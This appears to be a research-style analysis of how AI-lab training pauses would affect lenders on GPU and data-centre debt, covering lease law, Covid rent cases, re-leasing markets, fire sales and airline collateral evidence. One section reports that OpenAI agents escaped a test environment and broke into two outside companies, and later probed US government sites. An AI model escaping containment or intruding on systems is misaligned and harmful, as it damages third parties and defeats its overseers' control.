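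If governments banned new data centers, the exception in the Microsoft contract could let Anthropic cancel any block that Microsoft couldn't finish, while keeping the capacity it already had. The lenders on those unfinished sites could then be left without a completed building or a future tenant.

Chip leases can be stricter still. Many equipment leases contain a "hell or high water" clause, which makes the rent due even if the machines break down, become obsolete or stand idle. American commercial law imposes much the same obligation in business finance leases once the tenant has accepted the equipment. In a finance lease, the owner essentially just provides the money, and the tenant has to take complaints about the machines to the supplier.

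During the gas shortages of the 1970s, American pipelines signed take-or-pay contracts, which committed them to pay for large amounts of gas for years ahead whether or not they took it. Demand and prices fell in the 1980s, and the pipelines owed billions of dollars for gas they could not sell. Courts generally sided with the producers. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a federal appeals court reasoned that the producer in such a contract takes the risk of production and the buyer takes the risk of demand, so a weak market did not excuse the pipeline. Many producers still settled for a fraction of what they were owed, because they wanted to keep selling gas and the full bill could have bankrupted their customers. Cloud companies might well settle with AI labs in the same way.

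### What could excuse a lab from paying?

Contracts and the law offer several possible excuses for not paying. A force majeure clause excuses a party when a listed event outside its control, such as a war or a government order, prevents it from performing. New York's courts read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the tenant of a roller-skating rink could no longer get the liability insurance that its lease required. The state's highest court refused to excuse the tenant because the clause did not specifically cover the inability to get insurance. Many force majeure clauses also exclude payments, which remain due even if a listed event occurs.

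A change-in-law clause sets out who bears the cost of new legislation. It may let the supplier raise its price, require the parties to renegotiate, or allow one of them to end the contract if performing it becomes illegal. The wording varies so much that a lender would have to read each contract.

If a contract doesn't cover a pause, American courts can still apply two general doctrines. One of them, impracticability, excuses a party when an unexpected event, through no fault of its own, makes performance impossible or extremely burdensome. Complying with a government order can count as such an event. But a ban on training models would not make it illegal to pay rent.

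Frustration of purpose therefore suits a paused lab better. It applies when both sides can still perform, but an unexpected event has destroyed the reason for the contract. The classic case is *Krell v. Henry* (1903), in which a man rented rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, and the procession did not take place on the agreed days. The man could still have used the rooms, but he did not have to pay the balance.

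None of these doctrines helps a lab much if it pauses voluntarily, because the lab itself caused the event. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose. That might help them defend a pause to shareholders, but it doesn't reduce what the company owes Google.

An industry-wide pause agreed among the labs would probably not excuse them from paying either. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. If the government only allowed the labs to cooperate without breaking competition law, each lab would still have chosen to stop, so it would face the same bills as a lab that paused alone and have no better excuse for not paying them.

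A government order is a more plausible excuse, though labs would struggle to call it unexpected. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs, and the amended prospectus included a warning that Anthropic may "imminently" reach a level of AI-driven progress that triggers extra rules in its safety policy. A court might reasonably ask why a company that foresaw such an order had not negotiated a clause to cover it. If a regulator stopped a single lab because its model had failed a safety test, the supplier could also argue that the lab had brought the order on itself. That would be harder to argue if the order applied to every lab, regardless of how careful each had been.

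### How courts treated closed and half-closed businesses

American courts have ruled before on what a tenant owes when the government restricts its business. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a California car dealer leased a site for selling new cars a few months before the government restricted their sale during the Second World War. The landlord offered to lower the rent and let the dealer use the site for other business. The dealer left anyway, and the state's supreme court held it to the lease. The restrictions had made the business less profitable, but the site still had value and the dealer could still sell some cars.

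This precedent is awkward for a lab that has to move its chips from training to serving customers. A cluster can do other lawful work, so the lab would probably find it harder to show that its purpose was gone than a dealer whose lease had originally allowed only one kind of business.

Courts issued many more rulings after governments closed shops, restaurants and cinemas during Covid-19 in 2020 and tenants stopped paying rent. Landlords won most of the reported cases. Gap, the clothing chain, argued that the closure of its Manhattan stores had ended its lease. A federal judge ruled against it in 2021, partly because the lease covered government orders and still required rent.

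In *West Pueblo Partners v. Stone Brewing* (2023), a California appeals court decided that the brewer Stone still owed rent on its restaurant in Napa, even though the lease had a force majeure clause that mentioned government restrictions. The restrictions had hurt the restaurant's business, but the company still had enough money to pay. Anthropic, with its $131.9 billion, would have trouble using the same defense.

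Some tenants did win. A Caffé Nero in Boston had a lease that allowed it to operate only as a sit-down café. When Massachusetts banned indoor dining for about three months, a state judge held that the ban had frustrated the purpose of the lease and that the café owed no rent for those months. The lease stayed in force, and rent was due again once indoor dining was allowed.

A Florida bankruptcy court made a similar distinction in a case about a cinema owned by the Cinemex group. It excused the rent while the government kept cinemas closed, but not after they could reopen at half capacity. The cinema stayed shut because opening under that limit made little commercial sense, and the court treated staying shut as the tenant's own decision.

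The Hitz Restaurant Group in Chicago could serve takeaway food but could not seat customers. The force majeure clause in its lease covered government orders and did not exclude rent. The bankruptcy court reduced the rent in proportion to the share of the premises the restaurant could not use. The restaurant estimated that share at about 75%, so it owed at least 25% of the rent.

Under the Chicago approach, the reduction in a lab's rent would depend on how many chips had to stand idle. Chips are more interchangeable than a restaurant's rooms, since the same chip can often switch between training models and serving customers. A cap on capabilities R&D might therefore justify no reduction in rent, even if it ended most of the lab's research. If the government ordered 30% of the chips switched off, a lab with a similar clause could argue for paying 70% of the rent.

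A 30% cut in rent would be serious for a lender. A borrower at the minimum coverage of 1.35 in CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan could lose 26% of its cash flow before it had too little to pay its lenders (1 − 1 ÷ 1.35 = 0.26). The rent cut would reduce its cash flow by more than 30%, because its operating costs would not fall in proportion.

The Covid cases are imperfect guides because they mostly concern shops and restaurants, and none of those described here involved a take-or-pay contract for computing between very large companies. The table shows how a court might extend them to a pause, assuming the contract does not directly address the question.

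| Form of pause | Can the chips still earn money lawfully? | What the lab probably owes |
|---|---|---|
| One lab stops voluntarily | Yes | Everything |
| All labs stop by agreement | Yes | Everything |
| Government caps research or requires all computing to serve customers | Yes | Everything, even if demand is weak |
| Government orders some chips switched off | Some of them | Everything, or a reduced rent if a clause like the one in Chicago applies |
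| Government shuts the whole cluster for months | No | Uncertain; a court might suspend the rent until the cluster reopens |
| Government shuts the whole cluster for years | No | Uncertain, but the lab has a better case for ending the contract |

A shutdown order can also affect the supplier. If the order applies only to AI companies, a cloud company can still offer the promised capacity and demand the minimum payment. If it restricts use of the chips themselves, the cloud company may be unable to provide anything, and a lab would have a good argument that it need not pay. A hell-or-high-water lease is meant to defeat even that argument, so two lenders with identical chips in the same building could be in quite different positions because of the contracts behind their loans.

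Even a temporary suspension would hurt a chip lender. If a court excused six months' rent, the chips behind the specimen loan would lose about $1 billion of value while earning nothing, and the lenders could not get those months back.

A lab without money can also file for bankruptcy, which in the United States lets it reject contracts it no longer wants. The supplier is then left with a claim for damages alongside other unsecured creditors. The law limits a landlord's claim for future rent on a building to the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, up to a maximum of three years' rent. If the lease had twelve years left, the 15% would be 1.8 years' rent on one common reading of the rule. Chip leases and cloud contracts have no such limit, but a supplier with a large claim may still recover very little from an insolvent lab.

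An industry-wide pause might therefore make each lab less likely to default than a lab that paused alone, at least for the first year or two, but leave fewer buyers for the collateral of any lab that did default. Suppose lenders on the specimen loan would recover 90% of what they were owed after a unilateral pause and 60% after an industry-wide one, losing 10% or 40%. The industry-wide pause would then have to cut the probability of default by three-quarters to keep their expected loss the same. A short pause that left labs free to serve customers might conceivably do that, but one that lasted for years or shut down the chips would probably make default more likely as well as reduce recovery.

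## If one lab stops, who would take over its chips and sites?

If a lab pauses alone and then stops paying, its lenders hold chips and sites that its rivals still want. The lenders could lease the whole cluster to a new tenant or sell it, and they might lose nothing. Any loss would depend on how quickly they could get the chips back in use, and at what rent.

### Why lenders might lose nothing

If the lab fails, its customers will buy from its rivals, who will need more chips to serve them and will still want chips for training. New clusters take time to build, but the failed lab's cluster already has a building, power and cooling. Labs have paid heavily for capacity they can use quickly, as Anthropic did with its short-notice rentals.

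Rents have also been rising. Two rental indexes for Nvidia's B200, a chip from its recent Blackwell generation, rose by 20% and 40% in the three months to early December, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

The best precedent for re-leasing (renting chips or a site to a new tenant after the first one leaves) is Colossus, the cluster near Memphis that xAI built to train its Grok models. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity on the chips already installed there to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's head of computing said the company would use Colossus for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

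The rent was also high. Four months of it would equal the $5 billion xAI borrowed in June 2025, in a loan that reportedly gave lenders a claim on Colossus. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the rent would cover the loan, because SpaceX has to pay its running costs out of the rent and the deal also covers capacity at the newer Colossus 2.

A group of tenants has also left the market recently with little visible effect. In the autumn of 2026, new rules restricted Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. The head of General Compute, a neocloud, told TechCrunch that perhaps one gigawatt of computing would come back onto the market, which he did not think was enough to cause a serious glut. A gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, according to an October estimate by Jensen Huang, who was then Nvidia's chief executive.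 The index provider Ornn saw one small dip in on-demand rents when the rules arrived, and its competitor Silicon Data saw no effect on demand. This is encouraging for lenders, but it covers only a few weeks, and some of the capacity may not have come back yet.

### What chips rent and sell for

The rental indexes agree more on the direction of prices than on their level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the prices of completed rentals of the older H100 chip with advertised rates, which were much higher in mid-October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a third estimate for the Blackwell chips, in addition to Сизов's two.

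| Chip | Measure | Date in 2026 | Rent per GPU-hour | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed neocloud rentals | October 16 | $2.74 | Up 4.6% in 30 days |
| H100 | Median advertised rate | October 12–18 | $3.53 | Not given |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis index | Early December | $6.62 | Up 20% in three months |
| B200 | Ornn index | Early December | $8.92 | Up 40% in three months |
| B200 | Implied rental price | November 28 | $9.52 | Up 4.7% in a week |
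| B300 | Implied rental price | November 28 | $10.85 | Down 5.7% in a week |

The highest index figure for the B200 is 44% above the lowest. The example loan can absorb a price fall of only 16.7% after selling costs, so a lender who relied on the wrong index might have no cushion.

Some evidence points to a weaker market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply late in the year. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, also from The Information, cites brokers who said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed. At the end of November, Parekh wrote that Anthropic was returning chips to SpaceX and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour.

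Even after the 29% cut, $11 is higher than every B200 figure in the table and slightly above the one for the B300. SpaceX may have been charging more than customers would pay. But the rental indexes may be slow to reflect a glut if sellers leave servers idle before they accept lower prices. On present evidence, rents for recent chips were higher in early December than three months before, and it is too soon to tell whether the overhang will reverse that.

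Spot rents for the H100 fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis data that Feeley cites. A lender who had to find a new tenant in October 2025 would have had a much harder time than one looking in late 2026.

It is also unclear how long tenants can afford rising rents. In 2026, GPU rents rose while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Tenants therefore have to get more tokens out of each chip, and better software and more efficient models have helped them do so thus far.

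Resale prices are harder to find, and the best ones are older. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a working cluster entirely from second-hand parts, collected prices up to March 2026. A used H100 cost about $18,500. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, from the generation before, cost $1,900, or 84% less than at its launch in 2020. The older V100 had fallen from $10,000 in 2018 to $60. In their data, the chips lost value faster as they aged, but the price curves are based on a handful of eBay listings, and large clusters are rarely sold there.

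Rental and resale prices suggest why a lender would rather rent out an H100 than sell it. At $2.74 an hour, a chip that was busy all year would bring in about $24,000, more than its resale price in March. Most of that rent is not profit, because it also has to cover the server, building, power and staff. But a lender who pulls the chips out and sells them gets nothing for the rest of the working cluster.

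### Getting control and keeping the cluster running

The lender needs the legal right to take over a cluster before it can rent it out. If the borrower is a neocloud that has lost one customer, the lender may not have to use that right, because the neocloud can look for a new tenant itself. If the lab owns the cluster, or an SPV with no staff does, somebody else has to take over. The lender then needs continued access to the building, power supply and software, which is easier to get if it agreed this with the landlord and suppliers when making the loan.

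The 2025 xAI loan reportedly gave its lenders the right to take over Colossus and rent it out. McNulty's is the only public account of this right, and it doesn't explain how the handover would work. The debt consisted of a term loan B (a loan sold to institutional investors), a fixed-rate loan and senior secured notes, according to Fortune (2025). xAI paid as much as 12.5% interest on the debt, so the lenders don't seem to have thought the right made the loan safe.

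The lenders had bargained for the right to rent out Colossus capacity to another AI company, but they probably never used it. In March 2026, lenders were told to expect full repayment of about $17.5 billion of debt tied to X and xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). Two months later, SpaceX itself rented out Colossus capacity to another AI company.

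SpaceX had advantages that a lender would lack. It already employed the people who ran the cluster, and it was not in default, so it could wait for a good offer. Its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the company renting out "select compute capacity" while training Grok 5 on other chips. The deal is good evidence that a rival will pay for a training cluster, but much weaker evidence that a credit fund could have arranged the same deal after a default.

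The operators matter because large clusters break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. McNulty calculates that a cluster the size of Colossus, with 200,000 GPUs, would have about 50 GPU failures every day. Some faulty chips produce wrong answers without crashing, which can ruin days of training before anybody notices.

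A lender could pay the lab's engineers to stay or hire a cloud company to replace them. But rivals might be recruiting the same engineers, and a replacement team would need time to learn the cluster's quirks. On this point, a lender to a neocloud is much better off than a lender to a lab that runs its own machines, because a neocloud still has its engineers after it loses a customer.

### Wiping, testing and finding a tenant

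The old tenant's data has to be erased from the machines before a new tenant can use them. For a frontier lab, that data includes its models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief could use them to copy the model. Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to improve the security of its weights. A lab that careful about security would presumably want to supervise the erasure, even if it was no longer paying rent.

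The lender then has to find out which chips still work properly. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their used GPUs, removed the bad ones and kept 10% more GPUs than they needed, as spares. Their V100s were several years old, so a newer cluster could probably run with fewer spares. At Colossus, a 10% reserve would mean 20,000 chips earning no rent.

A tenant that wants the chips for inference may be easier to satisfy than one that wants them for training. One faulty GPU can stop a training job running across thousands of chips, but an inference provider can often send requests to another server. Anthropic's use of Colossus for inference fits this pattern, although Anthropic may have chosen inference because that was where it most needed capacity.

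The chips behind the specimen loan lose about $167 million of value a month, so they would lose about $500 million during a three-month search for a tenant. The lender would also have to pay engineers.

The number of companies that could use the cluster depends partly on its chips. Nvidia's GPUs are the easiest to re-lease because nearly every AI company has software that runs on them. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) work well for Google and Anthropic, but a company whose software is built for Nvidia's chips would have to adapt it and retrain its engineers. Lenders have already helped finance TPUs for Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would be the obvious company to take them, and it could negotiate a low price because there would be few other bidders.

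The number of TPU users seems to be growing. EconoTimes reports that the investment bank Evercore ISI expects Google to sell $75 billion of TPUs to outside customers in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028. If those forecasts are right, a lender with a TPU cluster in 2028 should have more possible tenants than it would today.

### Agreeing a new rent

A tenant's rent depends heavily on how long it is willing to commit. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by rent per megawatt of power capacity. The comparison includes IREN and Nscale, which both rent out AI data centers.

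| Tenant's commitment | Contract | Annual rent per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40m |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | $22m–50m |
| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20m |
| Five years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2m–18.7m |
| Five years | Nscale's average | $13.45m |
| Five years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7m |

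The contracts cover different chips and services, and some date from before the recent rise in rents, so contract length does not explain the whole gap. Even so, one year at $40 million brings in about as much as four years at $9.7 million. Spread over five years, the cost of building the capacity is $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year, which the Microsoft contract might not cover.

If one lab paused alone, a lender could therefore do very well from a series of short contracts, as long as the market stayed strong. But the lender would be at risk if a second lab stopped or the government extended the first lab's pause to the whole industry. SpaceX's original Colossus contract with Anthropic carried the same risk, and by the end of November 2026 SpaceX was already taking chips back.

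A cautious lender would probably accept a lower rent in exchange for a contract that lasted as long as the debt. If the old tenant was paying a high rent under a short contract, the new one might not bring in enough cash to repay the loan on its original schedule. The lender might then have to extend the loan, even though the chips would be wearing out.

### Rivals that want the chips but cannot borrow

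A rival that wants to buy a cluster usually has to borrow, and that became much harder in the autumn of 2026. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September, Parekh reports. Ma (2026) wrote in July, in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, that investors' demand was already falling just as the hyperscalers were selling more bonds.

The neoclouds have suffered most. They spend far more cash than they earn, according to Gibson's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (2026). In October, one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded more than 15%, and bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that the company would default. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational. Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for riskier bonds was effectively closed, according to Second Order by TKN's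 *Neoclouds Stack* (2026).

Debt backed by good contracts remained cheaper. About 96% of CoreWeave's debt costs around 7%, because most of its customers have high credit ratings, but investors want 15–16% on its plain bonds (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*). Insurance rules widen this gap. Life insurers are among the largest lenders to data centers, and Feeley notes that they must hold about nine times as much capital against a B-rated bond as against an A-minus one.

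Higher interest rates reduce what a buyer can pay for chips. Suppose a cluster will earn the same amount every year for four years, and the buyer borrows the whole price. The buyer can pay 3.39 times the yearly earnings at 7% interest, but only 2.85 times at 15%, or 16% less. A lender selling the chips behind the specimen loan would lose nearly its whole cushion from this drop alone, even though the chips were earning as much as before.

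That leaves the companies with cash or strong credit: the hyperscalers, SpaceX and perhaps one or two labs. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He said SpaceX could still borrow $40 billion for GPUs because it also earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet. Musk has an interest in making SpaceX's competitors look weak, but the bond prices support much of the claim.

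Tight credit is less of an obstacle to re-leasing than to a sale, because a rival that rents the cluster pays month by month and doesn't have to raise billions of dollars first. The lender still bears the risk that the chips will lose value, so it has to choose between keeping a good cluster with a tenant and selling now at a poor price.

Tight credit also means that fewer new data centers get built to compete with existing ones. Parekh reports that at least 47 large American projects have been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and that the research firm Bernstein thinks only about 35% of the planned capacity is credible. That may be one reason rents have risen while AI bonds have fallen.

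It should help lenders with a claim on a finished site even more. Feeley expects a surplus of chips in 2027 but a continuing shortage of power. Unfinished sites are much less attractive. Microsoft has reportedly pulled out as the main tenant of Nscale's planned data center in Loughton, England, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. If a lab stopped, its rivals would probably compete for its working sites and leave its lenders with the unfinished ones.

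### How far rents would fall

All of this assumes that the rivals have room for the chips. If they have to absorb a lot of them at once, rents will fall until they are willing to use them all. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far:

**P1/P0 = (q0/q1)^(1/ε)**

P0 is the rent before the lab leaves and P1 is the rent afterwards. q0 is how much computing the remaining buyers used at the old rent, and q1 is how much they must now absorb. ε is the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers respond to price. A 1% fall in rent makes them want about 2% more computing if ε is 2, but only about 0.5% more if ε is 0.5.

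The formula assumes that ε is the same at every price, so that demand is proportional to P^(−ε), and that the supply of chips is fixed. A fixed supply is a reasonable assumption for a short period, because the chips already exist and their owners will usually run them as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs.

Suppose a lab that uses 15% of the chips on the market leaves entirely. The other buyers, who were using 85% of the chips, now have to absorb all of them, so the rent falls to 0.85^(1/ε) of its old level. The table also covers a lab with 30% of the market and shows what lenders on the specimen loan would recover if they sold the chips after three months without payments. The recovery figures are based on resale prices falling as much as rents. They are after 10% selling costs and exclude unpaid interest.

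| Elasticity (ε) | Rent falls, lab with 15% | Recovery rate | Rent falls, lab with 30% | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 100% | 16% | 94% |
| 1 | 15% | 96% | 30% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 81% | 51% | 55% |

Both market shares are illustrative, not estimates for any particular lab. Lenders to a small lab can more or less rely on the current market price, because a few thousand extra chips will not change it. A very large lab's exit would lower both the price its lenders could get for its chips and the value of the chips that secure everyone else's loans.

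The elasticity of demand for AI chips is not known, but the market for tokens gives a rough indication. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that paid token use rose by 79% between October and November 2026, while the average price fell by 39%. If the lower price had caused all the extra use, the elasticity would be about 1.2. That figure is too high because demand was already growing quickly. The average price may also have fallen only because customers moved to cheaper models. Demand for chips may respond to price differently from demand for tokens, and it is probably less elastic in the first few weeks, when rivals have fixed budgets and contracts, than after a year.

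The formula probably overstates the fall in rents in one respect, because the lab's customers would take their work to its rivals. In the example company from the previous proposals for reallocating computing, 19% of the chips served customers. If a lab with 15% of the market used the same share for customers and its rivals took over all that work, the rivals would need about 88% of the market's chips at the old rent. At an elasticity of 1, rents would then fall by 12% instead of 15%.

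Growth in the rivals' demand would also help fill the gap left by the 15% lab. Their demand would have to grow by about 18%, which would take a little over three months at 5% a month if no new chips arrived. New chips would arrive, but rivals that could rent a used cluster might order fewer of them, which would shift some of the loss from the lenders to Nvidia.

For specialized chips, what matters is the lab's share of that kind of chip. A lab with 15% of all AI computing might use 40% of the TPUs (another invented figure). If the lab stopped and nobody else could switch to TPUs, their rent would fall by 40% at an elasticity of 1, while a lender who had looked only at the overall market would have expected a 15% fall.

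### What happened when labs stopped in 2026

Labs halted training on their own at least three times in 2026. The first halt came in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the halt covered only some training.

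OpenAI stopped again in September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It promised to resume only when it had more safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The halt covered training and evaluation of the latest models, and any inference in which they used tools, according to a report from China's state broadcaster (吴, 2026, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*). Chips that ran older models for customers could keep running.

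Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was a precaution and did not follow an incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The delay may not have left any chips idle. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training some models and would use the time and chips for the later stages.

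Nobody has documented a lab releasing capacity or missing a payment because of these halts, or any debt price moving in response. AI borrowing collapsed between June and September, while OpenAI was halting its training, and CoreWeave's bonds fell in October, but Parekh attributes the credit squeeze to project delays, heavy debts, local opposition and doubts about future revenue. The news that Anthropic was returning chips to SpaceX appeared on the same day as the news of its training delay, but there is no evidence that one caused the other.

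The halts were also a weak test of what lenders would face, because six weeks is too short for a lab to get out of even its most flexible known long-term contract. If Anthropic had given SpaceX 90 days' notice on the first day of such a delay, it would still have owed almost seven weeks' rent when training resumed.

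## Why would creditors recover less when the whole industry is in trouble?

The best buyer for a specialized machine is usually another company in the same business. If one company fails alone, its lenders can sell its machines to its competitors. But if whatever made it fail also hurt the competitors, they may be unable to buy when the lenders need to sell. *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) built a theory of borrowing on this point, and other economists have since tested it using data on aircraft and defaulted bonds.

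### The missing buyers

The argument has five steps:

1. A specialized asset is worth most to companies that already know how to use it. An airliner earns more for an airline than for a bank.
2. A company defaults, often because of a shock that also hits its competitors, such as a fall in demand.
3. The competitors cannot raise the money to buy its assets, or no longer have a reason to.
4. An outsider buys the assets instead and pays less, because it has to hire people to run them and may worry about overpaying for something it doesn't understand.
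5. Lenders who foresee this lend less against such assets, or charge more.

The sale in step 4 is a fire sale, a forced sale below the asset's value in its best use. Because of step 5, the risk of a fire sale makes borrowing more expensive even for companies that never default. Shleifer and Vishny used this to explain why the amount companies can borrow varies by industry and over the business cycle.

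A formula much simpler than their model captures the main idea:

**Price = the larger of U and the smaller of V and M**

V is what the asset is worth to the best buyer in the industry, M is the money that buyer can raise, and U is what an outsider would pay. The industry buyer won't pay more than V and can't pay more than M, so if either is below U, the outsider gets the asset. The table applies the formula to the chips behind the specimen loan, using invented values and assuming outsiders would pay $3 billion.

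| Situation | Worth to the best industry buyer (V) | Money it can raise (M) | Price | Recovery rate after 10% costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal market | $8bn | $10bn | $8bn | 100% |
| Competitors short of money | $8bn | $5bn | $5bn | 75% |
| Competitors forbidden to train | $5bn | $10bn | $5bn | 75% |
| Both | $5bn | $4bn | $4bn | 60% |

The chips sell for $5 billion whether competitors are short of money or banned from training, but lending would raise the price only in the first case. Competitors who are short of money could borrow another $3 billion from a lender who expects to be repaid, since the chips are still worth $8 billion to them. Under a ban, the chips earn less, so competitors would not pay more even if they could borrow more. Strictly speaking, a sale under the ban is not a fire sale, because the chips have no better lawful use while the ban lasts.

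A unilateral pause does not change V, but it could still cause a fire sale if the lab's rivals could not borrow, as many neoclouds could not in the autumn of 2026. An industry-wide pause on training lowers V on the first day for every lab that obeys it, including those with plenty of cash. M might stay steady for a year or two, because labs such as Anthropic have large reserves, and then fall as their computing bills outgrew their revenue. Lenders are therefore more likely to face low V and low M together late in a long pause than early in a short one.

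### What struggling airlines got for their planes

Aircraft are a good test of the theory because they have almost no use outside aviation, yet airlines trade them often enough to leave a record of prices. The economist Todd Pulvino studied these sales in papers from 1998 and 1999. He found that airlines short of money sold their planes at an average discount of about 15%, while bankrupt airlines sold theirs at a discount of 25–35%.

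The lenders on the specimen loan break even at a 16.7% discount, so they would still be repaid in full at 15%. They would recover 90% of the debt at a 25% discount and 78% at 35%. Any market-wide fall in prices would be in addition to these discounts, because Pulvino's figures measure how much less struggling airlines got than other sellers of similar planes.

Part of the discount may come from poor maintenance rather than a lack of buyers. In *Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts*, Franks, Seth and colleagues (2021) attribute half of the discount to maintenance, because airlines in distress neglect their planes. They also found no evidence for the fourth step of the theory, which predicts that the planes go to less productive users. They conclude that economists have probably overstated the harm fire sales do to the wider economy.

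A lender bears the whole discount, whether it comes from poor maintenance or a lack of buyers, but maintenance is the only one of the two it can pay to fix. The same would apply to a GPU cluster. A lab running out of cash might stop replacing faulty chips, or lose the engineers who replace them, well before it missed a payment.

One airline's bankruptcy can also reduce the value of planes that other airlines have pledged to their lenders, because the bankrupt airline stops buying planes and may put its own up for sale. *Bankruptcy and the Collateral Channel* (Benmelech and Bergman, 2011) looks for this effect in the prices of airline debt.

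Airlines tend to go bankrupt in years that are bad for all of them, so debt prices could fall for that reason alone. To account for this, Benmelech and Bergman found the serial numbers of the planes behind 198 slices of airline debt and matched them to a database of fleets. They could then compare debt secured on models that bankrupt airlines flew with debt secured on other models, even when the same airline had issued both. A bad year for flying should affect both kinds of debt, but a shortage of buyers for one model should affect only the debt secured on it.

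Debt backed by aircraft yielded an average of 2.08 percentage points more than US government debt when no bankrupt airline flew the same models, and 3.39 points more when at least one did. These are raw averages, but the effect remained when Benmelech and Bergman controlled for the airline, the particular debt and the year. It was larger for junior debt of weak airlines and smaller for debt backed by planes that many airlines could use. It lasted only as long as the bankruptcies did.

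If a borrower had to refinance the specimen loan at an extra 1.31 percentage points, it would pay about $79 million more in interest each year. So other companies' trouble can raise the costs of a borrower that has done nothing wrong, and perhaps push it into default too.

A type of AI chip corresponds roughly to a model of aircraft, so lenders with a claim on GPUs would have some protection if a lab that used mostly TPUs failed. They would have less protection in an industry-wide pause, because labs would stop buying chips of any type for training.

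Aircraft lenders seem to consider the resale market when they set loan terms. In an earlier study, Benmelech and Bergman found that airlines could borrow more cheaply, and borrow more of a plane's value, when many other airlines could use the plane. In a 1998 FedEx deal, the safest slice of the debt came to 38.7% of the planes' value, and all three slices together came to 68.8%.

Aircraft lenders also have legal and financial help that chip lenders usually lack. Section 1110 of the US bankruptcy code exempts them from the automatic bar on seizing a bankrupt company's property. In many deals, a bank or similar company also promises to pay the interest for up to 18 months after a default, so the lenders can wait for a better price.

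### Why defaults and low recoveries come together

Most of the evidence from other industries comes from bonds. A bond's price just after default is a rough measure of what investors expect to recover. *The Link Between Default and Recovery Rates* (Altman, Brady and colleagues, 2002) uses these prices for about 1,300 mostly American bonds that defaulted between 1982 and 2001. The default rates below are for high-yield bonds, which are riskier, and the losses include a missed interest payment.

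| Year | Share of bonds that defaulted | Price after default, per dollar of debt | Investors' loss on all high-yield bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10.1% | 23 cents | 8.4% |
| 1991 | 10.3% | 36 cents | 7.2% |
| 1997 | 1.3% | 54 cents | 0.7% |
| 2000 | 5.1% | 26 cents | 4.0% |
| 2001 | 9.8% | 26 cents | 7.8% |

The default rate was about eight times as high in 2001 as in 1997, but investors lost about twelve times as much because they also recovered less on each defaulted bond. An investor who forecast the 2001 default rate perfectly but assumed 1997's recovery rate would have underestimated losses by about a third. Over the whole period, each extra percentage point in the default rate was associated with a price about 2.6 cents lower for defaulted bonds. The default rate alone accounted for about half of the year-to-year variation in recoveries.

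Economists disagree about why. One explanation is that a recession could both push companies into default and reduce what their assets can earn. But Altman and colleagues found that economic growth explained recoveries much less well than the default rate did. They attribute low recoveries to a shortage of buyers for the defaulted bonds themselves. Only a few specialized funds buy defaulted debt. At the end of 2002, these funds had about $60–65 billion, while the distressed and defaulted debt on the market was worth almost $500 billion at its reduced prices.

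If that explanation is right, a lender who keeps its loan and waits for the collateral may recover more than the bond price suggests. Under Shleifer and Vishny's explanation, keeping the loan would not avoid the loss, because the machines themselves lack buyers.

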